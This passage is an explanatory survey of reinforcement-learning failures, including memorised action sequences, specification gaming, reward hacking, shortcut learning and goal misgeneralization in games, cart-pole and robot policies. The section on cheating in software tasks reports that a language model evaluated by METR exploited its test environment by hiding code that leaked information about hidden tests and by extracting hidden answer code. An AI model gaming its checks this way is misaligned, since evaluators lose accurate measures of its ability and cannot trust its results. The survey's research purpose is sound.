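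Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested a program called the Brute that did this deliberately. It stored the histories it had tried, replayed the best one so far, and occasionally changed an action at random to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions to discourage this strategy. At each step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes, after 50 million frames of play.

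| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's hardly changed. But each program had also trained with sticky actions before it was scored with them. DQN's results therefore show that it can learn without relying on exact repetition, but they don't show whether a policy it learned in the deterministic games would still have scored well with sticky actions. An earlier experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, gives more direct evidence on that question. In that experiment, game-playing networks that had memorised action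 sequences did much worse under mild randomness. Networks trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but were more robust.

### Timers, scoreboards and clouds

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues found policies that relied on the timer in the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*. They trained agents on 47 levels, with a reward for moving forward, and tested them on 11 new ones. Maps of which pixels most affected the agents' actions highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen. Clouds and background textures also stood out, probably because they scroll backwards as the character advances.

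In a more direct test, the researchers showed an agent only the scoreboard. It still reached a training reward of about 5,000, the same as agents that saw the whole screen. The timer doesn't show where obstacles are, but if an agent plays a level the same way every time, each moment on the timer corresponds to one place in the level.

Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so these gains are modest but probably not due to chance. They suggest that the scoreboard had hurt performance on new levels, though the agents could still have relied on other features, such as the clouds.

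Song and colleagues reproduced the problem in a linear control task. The policy received 100 inputs that encoded the system's state the same way in every level and 1,000 that encoded it differently in each level. With only one training level, the policy could act equally well using either group or any mixture of the two. The gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. In this task the researchers built the misleading correlation into the observations, whereas the Sonic timer tracked progress only because the agent played consistently.

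### Taking over from another agent

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, started trained agents from states that other agents had reached. For each of four simulated walking or hopping robots, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, 160 in all. Each agent ran 200 episodes, and the researchers took five states from each of the 100 best. Another agent then took over from those states and failed if the robot fell.

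This design avoids a weakness of the 625-start test by Whitley and colleagues, in which many starts were unrecoverable. Here, an agent had already continued successfully from nearly every test state. The table gives the average percentage of failures when both agents had trained with the same algorithm. SAC is an off-policy algorithm that also rewards the policy for varying its actions.

| Robot | SAC, original agent | SAC, agent taking over | PPO, original agent | PPO, agent taking over |
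|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9 | 38.0 | 3.9 | 81.6 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.8 | 26.9 | 0.0 | 70.1 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.4 | 32.6 | 0.9 | 56.5 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.5 |

Ant did well because it has four legs and rarely falls over. On the other robots, results varied greatly between agents, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points for SAC on Humanoid. Two algorithms designed to tolerate small observation errors also failed often, because another agent's states can be very different from the agent's own.

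Lan and colleagues mapped the states visited by six of the best Humanoid agents and found almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same algorithm. In videos, each agent usually ran with its upper body fixed in a distinct posture. An agent that took over from another had to move the robot into a new posture without losing its balance, something it had seldom practised.

Suau and colleagues interpret these failures as a simple form of policy confounding. The evidence for this is weaker than in the Frozen T-Maze, because Lan and colleagues didn't test whether the networks ignored information they needed. An agent can also fail in an unfamiliar posture because it never learned what to do there. Still, SAC's results show that learning from a replay buffer doesn't prevent this kind of failure on harder tasks.

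### Why varied starts may not give varied experience

A wide start-state distribution varies where episodes begin, but the policy largely determines which states follow. Under the state-visitation weights of Agarwal and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.99, the first state of each episode gets 1% of the weight and the states visited later get the other 99%.

A good cart-pole policy quickly narrows the range of states it visits. According to the linear equations, the four published gains in the worked example bring a cart that starts at rest a metre from the middle to within about 10 cm of it after five seconds. At least half the steps in a full 10-second episode therefore come from near the middle, even if every episode starts far from it.

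Varying each variable in the starting state separately can still leave out the combination that would expose a shortcut. In the Frozen T-Maze, both signals occur throughout training, but once the policy settles, it never takes the top route after a purple signal. Key2Door would need some training episodes that start near the door without the key.

Varied starts may not prevent memorisation. Machado and colleagues note that programs like the Brute still perform well when an Atari episode begins with a random number of idle steps or from a randomly chosen point in a human player's game. The game is deterministic after the start, so a program can learn a separate sequence of actions for each of a limited number of starts. In Freeway, the idle steps have no effect.

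To test how the source of the extra starting states matters, Lan and colleagues trained new SAC agents that began about 90% of their episodes from states visited by other SAC agents. On Humanoid, using states from one other agent raised the average failure rate in the takeover test from 38.0% to 55.7%, possibly because the new agent overfitted to that agent's paths. Using states from eight agents lowered the rate to 11.4%, and using 16 gave no further improvement.

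Self-Trajectory Augmentation, a less resource-intensive method, reuses states from earlier in the agent's training, when its policy was different. It saves states that were followed by high rewards, draws several at random, and starts an episode from the one with the lowest expected reward under the current policy. Choosing among five candidates reduced the Humanoid failure rate to 5.8%, with the same number of training steps as ordinary SAC. Picking a saved state at random instead gave a rate of 19.7%.

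## Specification gaming, shortcut, overfitting or wrong goal

A policy that scores well in training but then doesn't do what its designer wanted may be a case of specification gaming, overfitting, shortcut learning or goal misgeneralization. These terms come from different lines of work and overlap, but they suggest different fixes. It matters whether the problem is a reward for the wrong thing or training from too few starting states, because fixing one won't fix the other.

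### Failure in the training runs themselves

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks. It therefore failed at the intended task in the same training episodes where it scored highly. More varied starting positions for the blocks would probably not have helped, because flipping would earn the reward from those positions too.

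Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition that compares two reward functions. One can be the proxy that the designer wrote down and the other the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under each. The pair is hackable if the available policies include two, π and π′, for which

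J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Suppose a household robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both this proxy reward and the true reward. Cleaning only the other two rooms earns 0 under the proxy and 2 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. If the proxy also rewarded cleaning the bedroom, the two rewards would not rank any two policies in opposite orders.

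Hackability is a property of the two reward functions, so a pair can be hackable even if training never reaches a policy that exploits it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". They prove that when every policy is available, including those that choose actions at random, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

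Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition that depends on a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward R over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that is best under the proxy, π*, does worse than the base policy under the true reward:

J(π*, R) < J(π_base, R)

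*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a 2025 paper, uses this condition and describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. Hacking under this condition resembles a shortcut in that a correlation holds on visited states and breaks elsewhere, but here the unreliable correlation is in the designer's reward. Whether a policy counts as hacking also depends on the base policy. A pole balancer that lets the cart drift does much better than random pushes, so it wouldn't count as hacking against that baseline, but it could against one that holds the cart in the middle.

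### Failure only from other starts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish overfitting from shortcuts by which test a rule fails. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training pictures always had stars at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the objects appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their locations rather than their shapes.

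Geirhos and colleagues say a rule overfits if it works on the training examples but fails on new ones from the same distribution. A shortcut also works on those new examples, but fails on systematically different ones. The intended solution works on all of them, although they say that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

For a control policy, starting states take the place of pictures, and overfitting is the gap between training and test scores that Zhang and colleagues measured, with test starts drawn from ρ₀. The size of the gap depends on how ρ₀ is defined. If ρ₀ is the single state c, every new start is also c, so a deterministic policy in a deterministic simulation has no gap, and the memorised sequence of pushes is a shortcut. The same kind of policy would be overfitting if ρ₀ were Gymnasium's standard range and a fixed seed had produced only one training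 start from it. By the earlier estimates, a sequence memorised from that start would lose more than 400 of its 500 steps from nearly every new start.

Geirhos and colleagues also use "shortcut" for reward hacking, such as a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. In that sense, all specification gaming is shortcut learning. The two terms are distinct if "shortcut" covers only rules that do what the designer wants in training.

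### Wrong goal or lost skill

A policy that fails from new starts can fail in two ways. It may no longer do anything useful, which researchers call a capability failure, or it may skilfully pursue something other than the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, formalize the difference by comparing two explanations of a path τ that the policy takes under new conditions:

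p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible fixed rules d

p_agt is the probability of the path if an agent is pursuing some goal, and p_dev is its probability if a "device" is following a rule with no goal. The weights η are how plausible each goal or rule is before anyone sees the path. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the policy's reward is low under the new conditions and p_agt is larger than p_dev on average.

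Langosco and colleagues calculated both quantities for paths in a small grid maze with a fixed start and a fixed goal. When the goal moved, one kind of policy still went straight to the goal's old position. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that this path came from a goal-directed agent. Another kind had memorised the route from the fixed start and acted randomly elsewhere, so it got stuck when the start moved. The probability for its path was 6.7%.

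The second policy closely resembles the memorised cart-pole sequence. Langosco and colleagues expect narrow training to produce this result, because a policy needs varied experience to learn skills that still work when conditions change. Training from a single starting state is therefore more likely to produce a capability failure than a wrong goal.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the requirement that the system still be capable of the intended task under the new conditions. They provisionally call a system capable if tuning it for the task is quick compared with learning the task from scratch.

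*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the distinction matters for a policy that plans ahead with a learned model of the world. A better model reduces capability failures, but it can make matters worse if the policy has the wrong goal, because the policy then plans more competently towards that goal.

The table shows where each kind of failure appears. All of them can occur with a perfect training score.

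| Kind of failure | Intended outcome in training | New starts from the same distribution | Starts outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Fails | High score, but the outcome still fails | Varies |
| Overfitting | Achieved | Low score | Usually a low score |
| Shortcut, with loss of skill | Achieved | High score | Low score, with ineffective behaviour |
| Shortcut, with goal misgeneralization | Achieved | High score | Low score, with skilled pursuit of another goal |

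A system can belong in more than one row. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a designer can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then generalize badly from that goal.

### Is a narrow start a faulty specification?

According to the table, a policy that balances perfectly from c and fails elsewhere is using a shortcut. There is also an argument that it is gaming its specification:

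1. The training objective includes the start-state distribution and the time limit as well as the reward.
2. The designer chose them.
3. The policy maximizes that objective.
4. The designer wanted something else, namely a controller that works from every recoverable state for as long as needed.

If all four premises hold, the policy meets Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming.

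The formula for J(π) supports the first premise, since changing ρ₀ or the time limit can change which policy scores best. Krakovna and colleagues also include "the choice of training environment" in the task specification. In one of their examples, a simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking. They blame the designer's wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics, and say that such assumptions often involve details the designer never thought about. On this view, the second premise can hold even if the designer fixed the seed by accident.

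Skalse and colleagues exclude the starting states from the specification. They treat the start-state distribution as part of a fixed environment and compare reward functions within it. If the designer's only mistake was to train from a narrow set of starting states, the reward for each step is the same in training and in use, so there is no second reward function to compare.

The mistake can be expressed in their terms with some effort. Suppose 1% of episodes begin at c and the rest begin with the pole leaning 0.15 rad. The true reward counts the steps in every episode, while the proxy counts only the steps in episodes that began at c. By the earlier estimates, the memorised sequence lasts longer from c than the rule that uses the cart's velocity, but from the leaning start the sequence lasts 11 steps and the rule lasts 35. The memorised sequence therefore scores higher than the rule on the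 proxy but lower on the true reward, which makes this pair of rewards hackable. The example depends on the proxy treating identical states differently according to where the episode began.

Langosco and colleagues suggest another way to tell the two apart. A policy that exploits a faulty reward behaves in an unintended way but still scores highly on that reward, whereas a policy with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the training reward once conditions change. A cart-pole policy that drops the pole from a new start scores low under Gymnasium's ordinary reward, so by this test it is a generalization failure. A defender of the argument can reply that the policy maximized J, which includes ρ₀, and not the reward from every possible start.

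Shah and colleagues apply the same distinction to episode length. They trained an agent in a grid world where apples earned a reward, monsters chased the agent, and shields protected it. An agent trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, so it learned to collect shields. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting them after the monsters had gone and picked up fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to fix this. They classify the case as goal misgeneralization because the reward was correct but the short episodes left the goal ambiguous.

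The main objection to the argument is that it would make every generalization failure a case of specification gaming, because designers choose or accept all their training data. An image classifier that recognizes cows only on grass would be gaming its specification because someone chose the photographs. The term would then no longer distinguish a wrong reward from too little experience.

A defender can reply by separating what the designer meant to specify from what the training program sampled. If the designer specified Gymnasium's range and a fixed seed drew one start from it, the single start is an accident of sampling. If the designer specified c as the whole distribution, it is part of the specification. One test is whether unlimited samples from the specified distribution would remove the failure. They would expose the memorised sequence in the first case but not in the second, where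 every sample is c.

This reply exempts overfitting but not shortcuts, because shortcuts, as Geirhos and colleagues define them, persist however many samples are drawn from the training distribution. More photographs from the same source would still show most cows on grass. To exempt shortcuts too, the defender has to ask whether the intended outcome already fails in training. By that test, a policy that balances properly from c isn't gaming.

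AI alignment researchers have a similar dispute about "outer" misalignment, in which the designer's objective is wrong, and "inner" misalignment, in which the system's behaviour departs from a correct objective. *Pop quiz*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports how more than ten full-time researchers classified two descriptions of failures. Most called the first outer misalignment and nearly all called the second inner misalignment, although the second description was the first with more information added. The post concludes that sorting failures this way is misguided. *Outer vs inner misalignment* keeps the categories but sorts failures by their main cause, either incorrect training rewards or the way the policy generalizes from correct ones. *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* recommends deciding how to divide responsibility between the reward function and the training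 process.

The argument about c is sound if "specification" has the broad meaning that Krakovna and colleagues give it. This meaning correctly places responsibility on the designer, because the learning algorithm did what the designer asked and the designer could have widened the range of starting states. But it also groups a policy that works in every training episode with a robot arm that never stacks a block. The narrower meaning is more useful for finding a fix, because the policy needs more varied experience while the arm needs a different reward.

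### The cart-ignoring rule, and whether it has a goal

The rule that responds only to the pole may or may not count as specification gaming, depending on where the episode starts. In an episode from c, the cart hardly drifts and a designer watching would see nothing wrong. From the worst corner of Gymnasium's standard range, the cart drifts most of the way to the end of the track, yet the policy gets a full or nearly full score. If the designer wanted the cart to stay near the middle, the intended outcome has already failed in training, and the rule is gaming the reward and the time limit. A longer episode or a reward for staying near the middle would help, but more samples from the same range would make little difference.

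When the cart starts out moving outwards, the rule keeps the pole upright until the cart leaves the track. This looks like skilled pursuit of a different goal, "keep the pole up wherever the cart goes". Shah and colleagues allow this description because they require only that the behaviour fits a goal, not that the system represents or wants one. The rule probably also meets their capability condition, since changing its two weights on the cart's position and velocity would make it a full solution.

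The answer is less certain under Langosco and colleagues' definition. In their maze, a general description of how to reach one square from anywhere is much shorter than a list of moves for every square. For the cart-pole, the rule "push right when θ + kθ' is positive" is about as short as any statement of a goal. A fixed rule with two weights might therefore explain the path as well as a goal does, and the answer would depend on the weights η, which Langosco and colleagues acknowledge are hard to choose.

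Attributing a goal to this rule also doesn't improve predictions of its behaviour, because the formula already gives every push. The rule contains no plan that it could redirect if the motor or the track changed. Geirhos and colleagues recommend a version of Morgan's Canon, a principle from animal psychology, under which researchers should not credit a system with high-level abilities if shortcut learning adequately explains its behaviour. By that standard, researchers should describe the cart-ignoring rule as lacking a response to the cart rather than as having a wrong goal.

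### Pole balancers that wiggle the cart

In one pole-balancing case, a controller kept the poles up, but the designers objected to how it did so. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Evolving Neural Network Topologies* (Stanley and Miikkulainen, 2002) describes a harder task with a 1 m pole and a 0.1 m pole on the same cart. The network receives the positions of the cart and the poles but not their velocities, so researchers expected it to estimate the velocities from successive observations. Networks could keep the poles wiggling in the air without estimating velocities by moving the cart quickly back and forth.

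Gruau, Whitley and Pyeatt designed their new fitness function to prevent this. In the version Stanley and Miikkulainen give, a network runs for up to 1,000 steps, t is the number of steps it keeps the poles balanced, and θ₁ is the angle of the long pole:

F = 0.1 f₁ + 0.9 f₂

f₁ = t / 1000

f₂ = 0 if t < 100; otherwise f₂ = 0.75 / Σ (|x| + |x'| + |θ₁| + |θ₁'|)

The sum covers the last 100 steps, and fast or wide movements during those steps make it larger and reduce f₂. Suppose two networks both last 1,000 steps, so they would tie under f₁ alone. If one wiggles the cart and its four terms add up to 1 per step, its f₂ is 0.0075 and its fitness is about 0.107. If the other is calmer and its terms add up to 0.05 per step, its f₂ is 0.15 and its fitness is 0.235.

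Wiggling is specification gaming if the designers wanted a network that estimates velocities, because the network earns a high score in runs where it doesn't estimate them. If they only wanted the poles to stay up, wiggling is a valid solution. Similarly, the memorised sequence achieves the outcome from c, but a designer who wanted a controller that reacts to the pole could say that it had already failed, even though watching it run from c wouldn't reveal this.

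Networks could still succeed under the new fitness function without computing every missing velocity. Stanley and Miikkulainen show one with a single hidden unit that detects whether the two poles are falling towards or away from each other, instead of computing each pole's velocity separately. They call it clever and elegant. The wiggling networks also avoid part of the expected calculation, but the researchers didn't welcome them. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from undesirable to desirable and say there is no objective way to tell desirable solutions from undesirable ones.

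Gruau and colleagues also required the best networks to succeed from at least 200 of 625 starts, in a test like the one Whitley and colleagues used. The fitness function penalized unwanted behaviour within a run, while this test checked whether networks could balance from other starts. Stanley and Miikkulainen report averages of 286 to 300 successful starts for three methods that met both requirements.

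### Cheating on software tasks

Specification gaming can occur without a narrow set of starting states, as an evaluation of a language model illustrates. In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

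METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

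| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

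In these attempts, the model could get credit for a task without solving it within the rules. The failure therefore occurs in the scored run, as with the flipped Lego block, and is visible without changing the starting conditions. The "literal specification" is also ambiguous here, because the model satisfied the automatic scoring but broke the written rules, which may or may not count as part of the specification.

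METR's results come from an evaluation, so they don't show whether training rewarded similar behaviour. METR believes the prompts in its test set-up and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

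## The same pattern in games, robots and language models

The cart-pole training in the worked example is narrow because every episode begins at c. Training can also be narrow because a goal is always in the same place, one camera films every demonstration of a task, or every question has the same formatting. A policy can then learn to respond to that constant feature instead of the one its designer intended. Experiments with games, robot arms and language models show policies failing when the two features no longer occur together, and some also measured how much variety in training was needed to prevent the failure.

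### A coin that always lay at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It belongs to Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels automatically, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels, giving them only the pixels on the screen. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which also ended the episode.

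In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random reachable places, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This kind of failure, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, is called goal misgeneralization.

The training levels varied greatly in layout, so the agents learned to handle unfamiliar obstacles. Because the coin was always in the same place, however, "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward in every level, just as two cart-pole policies earn the same reward if they choose the same push in every visited state.

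The starting position helped create this tie. The agent always starts to the left of the coin, so running right leads to it. If some training levels had put the agent to the right of the coin, running right would have failed in those levels.

### How many random coins it took

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in a set share of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels (2,000 of 100,000) made the agents much less likely to miss the coin in the test, and larger shares helped more. The researchers reported the failure rates only in a graph. An earlier account of the experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), includes a similar graph, which a commenter, adamShimi, took to show that 2% random coins cut the failures to about a third.

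A simple calculation suggests why so few levels could make such a difference. If the coin is placed randomly in 2% of levels, an agent that runs right and misses the coin in all of them earns an average of 9.8 instead of 10. The difference is small, but it means that running right no longer earns as much as going for the coin. It also comes from a few episodes in which the agent earns nothing instead of its usual 10, so each of these episodes has a large effect on training. The agent doesn't need many new skills, because it can already get past obstacles and only has to learn where to go.

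According to adamShimi, the 2021 graph also showed agents dying or getting stuck more often as the share of random coins rose. He guessed that these agents had learned that running right wasn't enough but didn't yet have the skill to do better. The experiments don't test this.

The coin may have had some influence even on the agents trained without any randomly placed coins. An agent that ignored the coin would still run into it sometimes, and Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by treating the coin as invisible. The trained agents missed the coin less often than this estimate predicted.

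### Why the agents ran right

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires both training varied enough to teach robust skills and another goal that coincides with the intended one in training but not in use. They argue that most real tasks meet both conditions. Which goal an agent learns then depends mainly on the biases of its network and training algorithm. They expect agents to learn the substitute goal if it depends on simpler features than the intended goal, or if the agent achieves it more often during an episode.

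jbkjr and Langosco suggested that CoinRun agents learned to run right because it requires such simple actions. But the agents could instead have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall.

PPO also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent will get from each state. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and it fell once the agent had passed through. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin made no significant difference to the estimates. The critic had therefore learned to associate the wall with reward, while the policy had learned to move right, even though both were parts of the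 same network and trained on the same episodes.

Examining a network only on ordinary levels can mislead researchers about what it has learned. Other researchers had used a method that highlights which parts of the screen raise a critic's estimate, and on normal CoinRun levels the coin appeared to raise it. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with displaced coins, the coin generally had no positive effect on the estimate. Jacob Hilton, who worked on the original analysis, commented that the network had been trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the change in graphics may have contributed to the result.

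### Cheese, colours and keys

In a second Procgen game, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agents ignored it and went to the corner. The idea that agents learn simple actions explains this result less well than it explains the CoinRun result. As adamShimi pointed out, reaching a corner of a maze is much more complicated than running right, because the agent has to find a different route each time.

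The researchers also placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, using a larger region for each successive agent. Larger regions improved performance on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but the agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, a few coins scattered over the whole level had helped a great deal. The games differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but one plausible reason is that an agent that heads for the corner still ends up close to the cheese if it is always nearby, while running right fails completely when the coin is in the middle of a level.

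Gymnasium's standard cart-pole starts resemble the small region around the corner, because a policy can ignore the cart from most of them without losing reward. A few starts with a fast-moving cart might reveal more than many starts within 5 cm of the middle.

A third experiment separated colour from shape. Agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then chose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They went to the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting cases where the red line blocked the way. In the 2021 version, agents trained on a yellow gem almost always preferred a yellow star to a red gem. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted, since the training reward was equally consistent with "yellow" and with "line". Adding unrewarded yellow objects of other shapes to the training mazes would have made the reward favour shape over colour.

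In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Some agents spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

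Keys are a necessary step towards the reward, unlike the right-hand end of a CoinRun level. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may learn to collect keys because they find them more often than they open chests. The training mazes also had too narrow a range of key-to-chest ratios. Every maze contained both objects, but none had so many keys that collecting more was a waste of time.

### Camera angle as a cue in robot data

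Generalist robot policies are networks meant to carry out many tasks, sometimes on several kinds of robot. They typically receive camera images and a written instruction and output the robot's movements. Developers train them mainly to imitate recordings of robots performing the tasks, so a policy can learn a shortcut without a reward signal.

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied why such policies often fail outside their training data. In one simulated test, they instructed three policies to put a spoon on a towel, and all three consistently tried to pick up a coke instead. The training data, a collection of over a million recordings called Open X-Embodiment, included both tasks, but in different datasets.

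Xing and colleagues identify two causes in the way this collection was put together:

- **Little variety within each dataset.** Laboratories usually record a small set of tasks from similar viewpoints. Most of the datasets contain fewer than ten tasks.
- **Little overlap between datasets.** Of 182,158 tasks in the collection, only 165 appear in more than one dataset, and the images from different datasets also look very different.

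A camera angle or background can identify the dataset, which narrows down the task. A network can use this to predict many of the recorded movements without relying on the instruction.

### How much the viewpoint gives away

Xing and colleagues use information theory to describe the problem. Let u stand for what should determine the robot's movements, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v for what shouldn't, such as the viewpoint. The entropy H measures how uncertain each one is, in bits. The mutual information I(u, v) measures how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. They scale it to lie between 0 and 1:

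Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Now combine two datasets of equal size that have no tasks or viewpoints in common. If u and v are unrelated within each dataset, then

Ī(u, v) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total of the four entropies, one for u and one for v in each dataset. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and Ī is 1, so the viewpoint reveals the task completely. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each dataset, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and Ī falls to 1/3.

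Despite this fall, the viewpoint still shows which dataset a recording comes from, so the unscaled mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. But when each dataset is more varied, knowing the dataset leaves more of the task undetermined, so the instruction becomes more useful to the network.

Overlap between the datasets can remove the cue itself. Xing and colleagues give the bound

Ī(u, v) ≤ (4 − S) / (C + 4 − S)

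where S measures how much of the data involves tasks or viewpoints that both datasets contain. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 4 for complete overlap, when the bound is zero.

This bound holds only if the shared tasks and viewpoints are equally common in both datasets. Suppose both datasets contain the same two tasks and the same two viewpoints, but 99% of the first dataset shows task 1 and 99% comes from viewpoint 1, while the second has the opposite proportions. S is then 4 and the formula gives a bound of zero, but the viewpoint still predicts the task correctly 98% of the time, which can encourage a policy to learn a shortcut.

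### Why a network might prefer the viewpoint to the instruction

Xing and colleagues suggest that the size of the differences between datasets helps explain why a network would use a cue when the instruction is just as informative. In the data they analysed, images differed more between datasets than instructions did, as measured by networks that convert images and text into lists of numbers. They show that in a linear model, a feature that varies more gets a larger update at the start of training.

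For example, suppose a robot learns two tasks. The first is coded with instruction u = 1, viewpoint v = 3 and correct output 1, and the second has the same values with the signs reversed. A linear model computes w₁u + w₂v. The gradient on w₂ is always three times the gradient on w₁, so if both weights start at zero, training ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3. The instruction then supplies 10% of the output and the viewpoint 90%. If a tester pairs the first instruction with the second viewpoint, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the robot carries out the wrong task.

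The same calculation applies to the cart-pole's two velocities, whose ratio is about −1.5. If a linear policy started from weights of zero and learned by imitation to respond to the pole's angular velocity, about 31% of that response would come from the cart's velocity. By the equation in the worked example, errors would then grow by a factor of about 2.5 every second. A policy trained by trial and error would lose reward if these errors made the pole fall, but training only on recordings would not include the consequences of the policy's own errors.

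### Controlled tests with robot arms

To test the two causes separately, Xing and colleagues used ten simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. In each task, a robot arm has to pick up a bowl and put it on a red plate. The bowl starts in a different place each time, and the instruction gives its location. They built two datasets, each with its own set of bowl positions and its own range of camera angles, and trained policies on both together. They then tested the policies with the camera angles swapped between the two sets of bowl positions.

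One of the three policies tested, π₀, had already trained on large amounts of robot data. In the narrowest conditions, the policies relied on the camera angle and never succeeded in the swapped test. Widening the range of angles in each dataset, or moving the two ranges closer together, reduced this reliance and led to some successes in all three. Adding more bowl positions helped the two policies that received instructions but not Diffusion Policy, which receives only images. The policies stopped relying on the camera angle before they learned to complete the task, so a low success rate alone doesn't show that a policy still relies on a shortcut.

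Adding viewpoints could also reduce performance. In one test, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. The success rate of one policy, MiniVLA, fell to zero, because every viewpoint now identified a single task. Varying the viewpoint helps when the variation is independent of the task.

Xing and colleagues found the same problem on a real robot arm. They recorded 20 demonstrations of the arm moving a tissue bag, all from the left camera, and 20 demonstrations of it moving a snack bag, all from the right. After training π₀ on these recordings, they swapped the cameras. Human evaluators scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly followed the camera cue instead of the instruction, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

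| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each object from one camera only | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object recorded from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With artificial images of each scene from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

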